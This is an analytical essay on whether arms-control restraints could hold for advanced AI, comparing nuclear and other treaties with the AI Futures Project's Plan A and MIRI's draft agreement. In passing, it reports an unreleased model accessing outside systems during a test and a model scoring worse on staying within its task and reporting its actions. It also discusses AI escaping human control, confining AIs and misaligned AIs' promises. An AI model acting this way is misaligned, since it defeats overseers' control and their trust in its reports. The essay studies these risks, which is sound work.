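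President Trump wants a new nuclear treaty to include China. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump says that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks.

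### Why few countries have the bomb and none has used it since 1945

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build them, although a bomb could protect a weak state from invasion. Some had less need of one because the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret weapons work under American pressure. Making the material for a bomb also takes large plants, which inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of finding. But the treaty's record is good partly because India, Israel and Pakistan, which all built weapons, never signed it.

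Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret program until after the Gulf War of 1991. They did much better in North Korea, where they found in 1992 that the government's plutonium accounts didn't add up. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had 14 years' warning and didn't stop it, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Davidson likewise worries that a country might detect a breach involving data centers in time and still find the consequences of responding too severe.

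Scholars disagree about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation can explain restraint between nuclear powers, but the United States lost a war to North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, without using its own. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributed such restraint largely to a moral prohibition that had developed against using the weapons. Skeptics reply that nuclear weapons would have been of little use in the jungle and might have brought China or the Soviet Union into the war. They can also cite *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which about six in ten Americans approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers, even when told that it would kill two million civilians.

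The word "taboo" covers two different kinds of restraint. A president who doesn't use nuclear weapons out of horror is showing forbearance, while one who expects allies to desert and other countries to build bombs is avoiding consequences that any successor would also face. Leaders have probably felt both, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

The 81 years since Nagasaki without nuclear use are too short a record to show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through those years without it would have been about 44%. Even at 3.6% a year, it would have been about 5%.

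### What was visible at the start

Most of the features that mattered were in the treaty texts or in public knowledge when each restraint began.

| Restraint | Reasons to expect it to last | Reasons to expect trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Substitutes in prospect, penalties for staying out, years to correct a violation | Many small producers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little military value for a nuclear power | No inspections, and a veto over complaints |
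| ABM Treaty | Poor defenses, large and visible radars | Six-month exit, threats from countries outside the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large plants, American guarantees to allies | No agreed punishment, several holdouts |
| New START | Little to gain from more warheads | Fixed end date, China not included |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | Retaliation between nuclear powers | No similar protection for many other countries |

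In the clearest cases, the payoffs and the means of detection would have been a better guide to whether a restraint would hold than what the parties said they intended. The Soviet Union, for example, helped draft the ban on germ weapons and then broke it. But payoffs and detection could not have shown whether a given party would cheat when it could. Most other countries that joined the ban apparently didn't cheat, though they too could have done so undetected.

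These are only six cases, and anyone choosing them today already knows how they ended. If each case counts as either a success or a failure, a yes-or-no feature unrelated to success would still match all six outcomes one time in 64. Someone who tried 50 such features would have a better than even chance of finding at least one that matched all six by luck. Arms control is also rare, as Coe and Vaynman point out, so the treaties that exist come from unusually favorable situations. The features in the table deserve some trust because there are theoretical reasons for them that don't depend on these cases, but six cases can't show how much each feature matters.

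AI also changes much faster than the technologies in these cases. Scientists took six years to notice the illegal CFCs, and the Soviet germ program ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik exposed it. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the time available to respond starts at 12 months and falls below six months within two years. Of the violations described here, only the Krasnoyarsk radar was found and stopped before it gave the violator what it wanted, and a training run is much easier to hide than a radar the size of a large building.

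### AI restraints between governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round of talks would be in November. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these measures include no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps meant to help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation.

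On the scale used here, the channel is self-enforcing for accidents that both sides want to explain and depends on forbearance for other incidents. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want Beijing to know that it wasn't an attack. But a government might keep quiet about an incident that exposed a weakness, or describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue could also end over Taiwan, as the nuclear talks did.

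Presidents Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in November, known mainly from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations, and the second version would leave far more decisions to AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

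Leaders have selfish reasons to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons, since no president wants a machine to start a war against his wishes. The temptation to let a machine decide is greater in fast combat. A ship under attack by hundreds of drones might survive only if its AI fired without waiting for an officer, and the enemy couldn't tell from the shots whether anyone had approved them. An officer who approved every AI recommendation within a second would also satisfy the wording of the understanding. The understanding therefore depends on restraint where speed matters most. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors, but cheating would be even harder to prove because there may be no secret factory to find.

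### A company that held back a model

Anthropic limited access to its own product by restricting the release of Mythos. OpenAI went further several times in 2026. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, staying within its authorized task and reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

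OpenAI had something to gain by releasing Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the announcement came just before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But a release could have hurt the company if the model had attacked somebody's computers. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

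Publishing the decision let others criticize the company if it later lowered its standards, but did not give anyone else the power to stop a release. In *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs acknowledged that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks, and asked Congress for mandatory ones.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, only seven weeks after the cancellation, and released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. The episode shows that OpenAI would give up a planned release and several weeks of sales. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if a fix took a year and its rivals kept releasing better models.

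Holding back a release also leaves the company with the underlying capability. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the version it had shelved. This was a sensible way to fix the faults without starting again, but it means the company could have reversed its decision at any time.

Jackson's larger objection is that one careful company cannot restrain the others. He names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division as rivals that might exploit a delay. If the careful company and these four rivals each independently had a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 59%. Mandatory testing could maintain such restraint, provided that the penalty for skipping the tests exceeded what a company could earn by releasing first.

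## Two proposed agreements put to the tests

An American law on testing can't hold back a developer in China, so the most detailed plans for restraint start with an agreement between the two governments. MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Plan A is based on the belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It would let the development of stronger AI continue at a controlled pace, while MIRI's agreement would halt progress for as long as necessary, possibly for decades.

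### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story about what governments should do, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo described its four principles to 80,000 Hours. Governments buy time by forbidding rapid intelligence explosions. Companies publish how they train their AI but keep customers' conversations private. AI spreads widely enough that companies in several countries have models of similar strength. Finally, the buildup of computing power is reversible, which the threat to destroy data centers (MACD) is meant to ensure.

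In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not made a deal in 2029. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the two countries first stop all new training runs while they negotiate. In the early 2030s they resume training under a capability ceiling, which both raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make stronger systems safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

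Life would still change very fast. The economy would grow by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, a "citizen's dividend" would pay each person $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Growth like this could upset the balance of power. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as big as the second after ten years ((2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3). Plan A would therefore limit each country to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute.

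The plan would also change who owns the world's compute. The table compares the plan's figures, as reported by Forethought, with those in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* for a world without a deal.

| Share of the world's AI compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, 2031 | Just under 70% | 15% | 16% |
| Plan A, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Chips stored from before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |

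Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. He thinks that in the present race, AI systems are more likely than not to escape human control. If the race carried a 60% risk of catastrophe, for example, a 10% chance of adopting the plan would lower the overall risk only to 55.5%.

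Applying the tests to Plan A gives the following results.

| Test | Result | Decision leaders must keep making, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Maintained while both governments fear a race; forbearance if one stops fearing it | Stay in the deal: at every change of leader |
| Decisive lead | Maintained by the shared ceiling and growth limits | Hold back one's own economy: every year |
| Attack and defense | Maintained by new defenses and a ban on advanced open-weight models | Pay for defenses: with each generation of AI |
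| Threats | Forbearance if the rival would hesitate to destroy data centers | Stay willing to wreck one's own economy: at all times |
| Detection | Maintained, with a small share of chips untraced | Admit the rival's inspectors: every day |
| Change over time | Maintained, but harder each year as compute grows | Allow or ban new methods: many times a year |
| AI systems | Maintained until about 2040, then forbearance by the AI | Keep AI confined: every day. Hand over power: once |

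Until 2040, the plan relies more on confining AI systems than on trusting them. Alexander describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. The plan also calls for deals with misaligned systems, but *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word. In the story, lie detection becomes reliable only in 2037. After that, agreements between governments become more stable too, because a leader who wants to cheat needs an excuse for refusing a lie-detection test.

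### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so training a similar model the same way would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialized AI such as self-driving cars.

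The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in about two years.

These limits would soon lose much of their effect if algorithms kept improving. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year, a training run just under the monitoring threshold could, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one trained at the 10^24 limit today (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. MIRI would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for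 such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unapproved new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Members would use export controls against countries that stayed out. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt the violating project by other means.

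| Test | Result | Decision leaders must keep making, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Self-enforcing for a government sure that superintelligence would be fatal; otherwise maintained at best | Forgo superintelligence: at every change of leader |
| Decisive lead | Forbearance if a hidden project could win, because no legal project would be ahead of it | Keep the halt despite suspicions: at every alarm |
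| Attack and defense | Maintained; the halt gives defenders time to catch up with existing AI | Pay for defenses: every year |
| Threats | Maintained against weaker states; less certain against the two leading powers | Punish violators, including allies: at each violation |
| Detection | Maintained for big data centers; weaker for research | Admit inspectors and question scientists: all year round |
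| Change over time | Maintained if the research ban holds and chips don't accumulate too fast | Update the limits: whenever a new method appears |
| AI systems | Maintained by not training systems that could take over | Refuse stronger AI despite its benefits: every year |

MIRI acknowledges that a country could break out of its proposed agreement quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but MIRI decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for destroying the factories. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous, whereas under Plan A legal projects would be far ahead of it.

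### How long leaders would have to agree

Plan A would have to last through about three American presidential terms, from 2029 to 2040, while a 40-year halt would have to last through ten. If the United States and China each had an independent 10% chance of leaving in any four-year period, Plan A would have about a 53% chance of lasting until 2040, and the halt would have about a 12% chance of lasting 40 years.

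The AI Futures Project rejects a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, partly for this reason. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But countries might be less tempted to leave a halt, because none would have a huge stock of new chips or millions of expert-level AIs ready to use. If each country's chance of leaving were 3% per term instead of 10%, the halt would have a 54% chance of lasting 40 years, about the same as Plan A's chance of lasting 11 years.

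### Disputes that nobody wants to go to war over

Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can see the results. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. China's regulators approve it, but American regulators want a ban, because testing a model before release is less useful if the model can gain abilities afterward. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both countries accept a ban.

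*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers nothing between arguing and destroying data centers. International agreements, such as the World Trade Organization's, usually include a way to settle disputes that doesn't depend only on power. The essay argues that such a procedure probably wouldn't be easy to add, because two countries can deadlock and neither would let a third cast the deciding vote. One side might even destroy the data centers for an unrelated reason, such as knowing that its rival's economy depended on them more than its own did.

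Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks openness combined with improvised bargaining would still be a big improvement on today's race. But frequent disputes could end the deal. If governments had 20 serious disputes a year, each with a 1% chance of ending the deal, the deal would have an 11% chance of lasting 11 years (0.99^220). If each dispute had a 0.1% chance of ending it, the chance of lasting that long would be 80%.

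Smaller disputes could weaken the deal without ending it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company whose new training method makes its AI slightly smarter. The American safety agency's 200 employees are busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time the agency raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a crisis over it. The reader doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than half.

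A default rule would help, such as keeping any disputed method banned until both countries approve it, although the weaker country could then use its veto to hold back the stronger one. MIRI's numerical limits already have a similar default, because the old limit remains if the council can't agree on a new one. The research ban leaves more room for argument, since governments would have to decide whether a better self-driving car also counted as progress toward superintelligence.

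### What China would gain by signing, and by leaving

*AI 2040* predicts that China will want a deal because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, putting the American lead at about eight months and noting that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. As a confident rising power, China might doubt that being a few months behind could be fatal, or might expect to catch up. Kokotajlo accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but says it would strengthen America's. His reply answers the objection only if China, with less to fear, still sees enough benefit in a deal.

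Agreeing on terms could be just as difficult. Zvi reports that a commentator called Yishan thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. If so, Zvi thinks there may be no terms that both countries would accept without large concessions on other matters. Another critic points out that the interests of China's leaders differ from those of its people, since a rich and open AI economy could benefit ordinary citizens while weakening the party's control. The reply in that discussion was that losing the race would endanger those leaders much more.

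From the American side, Davidson objects in Forethought's essay that Plan A would help China too much. China would get a larger share of compute and see everyone's published algorithms. If the deal broke down, China would keep the algorithms even if someone destroyed the data centers. If nobody did, China would be much better placed to win than it is today, and he fears that its victory could produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase this danger.

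Plan A calls for other countries to catch up, both to prevent a monopoly and to give China a reason to sign. But catching up would also make it more rewarding for China to leave later. With the payoffs used earlier, deterring a violation required at least a 50% chance of detection. Suppose Plan A raises China's payoff for complying from 3 to 3.5, but raises its payoff for a successful breakout from 5 to 7. The required chance rises to 58%, even though the deal is better for China than before.

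Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so regulating American companies would slow them too. He expects the eventual arrangement to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. The two countries cooperated even while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets, but they had a common enemy. A deal on AI requires both governments to see uncontrolled superintelligence as a common enemy.

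To include skeptics, Buterin suggests that governments agree now to consider a pause if certain things happen, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic. Skeptics could accept this because they expect none of these things to happen. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would enforce it, since people have often rushed past supposed red lines.

### Who watches the inspectors

Both proposals require governments to watch computers closely. Plan A's taps would expose most AI use to governments, and the plan firmly guarantees privacy for only a small part of that use. It offers a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for another 100 million H100-equivalents. Its ban on advanced open-weight models would stop people from avoiding the taps by running such models themselves.

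*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* stresses that the plan has an elaborate system to punish secret training but none to punish spying on citizens. Two governments could therefore keep the rest of the deal and drop the privacy rules. A commenter argues more generally that for any plan governments could carry out, there is a similar one that gives them more power, and that they will prefer it.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Another defender expects European governments to demand private AI to protect their own secrets, and says companies could then offer it to everyone. The essay doubts that foreigners would get access to it.

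MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse the inspections and the tracking of researchers that it proposes. It argues that the alternative is worse, since a race could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. It suggests shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them. In both proposals, privacy depends on governments choosing not to abuse their powers, unless courts, voters or rival governments can detect abuse and punish it.

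### When the pause ends

A pause postpones the question of what would keep a world with superintelligence stable. Plan A proposes that AI systems do it. Once people are very certain that these systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. He argues that the main remaining dangers would then come from people, such as war or a secret AI project. Once those were contained, there would be no need to hurry, and he would let the AIs take until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe if they wanted that long.

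This proposal describes an end state in which AI systems enforce the order. A new president could no longer break it by changing policy. But everyone would depend on the AIs' aims, and Alexander expects each country, or its companies and citizens, to choose its own AIs' values. The AIs would then settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". People would have trouble telling whether the resulting promises were being kept. Each government would also be tempted to build a secret loyalty into the AI that guarded its missiles. The plan's main protection is that rivals could read the training code.

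An unstable pause would also pressure leaders to hand over power early. Suppose they see a 5% chance that the AIs are misaligned, and each year of further research would halve it. If the deal has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would be as bad as handing power to misaligned AIs, they should wait only one year. A second year would reduce the risk of misalignment by 1.25 percentage points but add about 2 points of risk from collapse. If the chance of collapse were 0.5% a year, they should wait three years.

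After the handover, superintelligence would help people plan the long-term future, including a treaty that would divide up space and ban slavery and torture. A reader asked how the AIs would become good enough at philosophy to define such things. A co-author agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

MIRI's agreement would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The possible conditions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Leaders could also require solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power, and MIRI leaves the details open to debate. A globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. These conditions describe when it would be safer to build superintelligence, but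 they don't settle who would control it. If the project were the only one in the world, whoever directed it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the agreement would only delay that risk.

Politics as well as technology might change during the pause. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement hopes that the United States and China could be as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now. Neither would then gain much by dominating the other, which would make a restart much safer. But France and Germany fought the Second World War before they became friends, and a pause on AI might not survive a war like that.

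Plan A could also lead to the shutdown MIRI proposes. According to Zvi, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down. If nobody ever learns to align superintelligence, Plan A allows its pause to continue indefinitely, and MIRI's conditions for restarting would never be met. The pause would then be the end state, and leaders would have to keep making the decisions in these tables for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.
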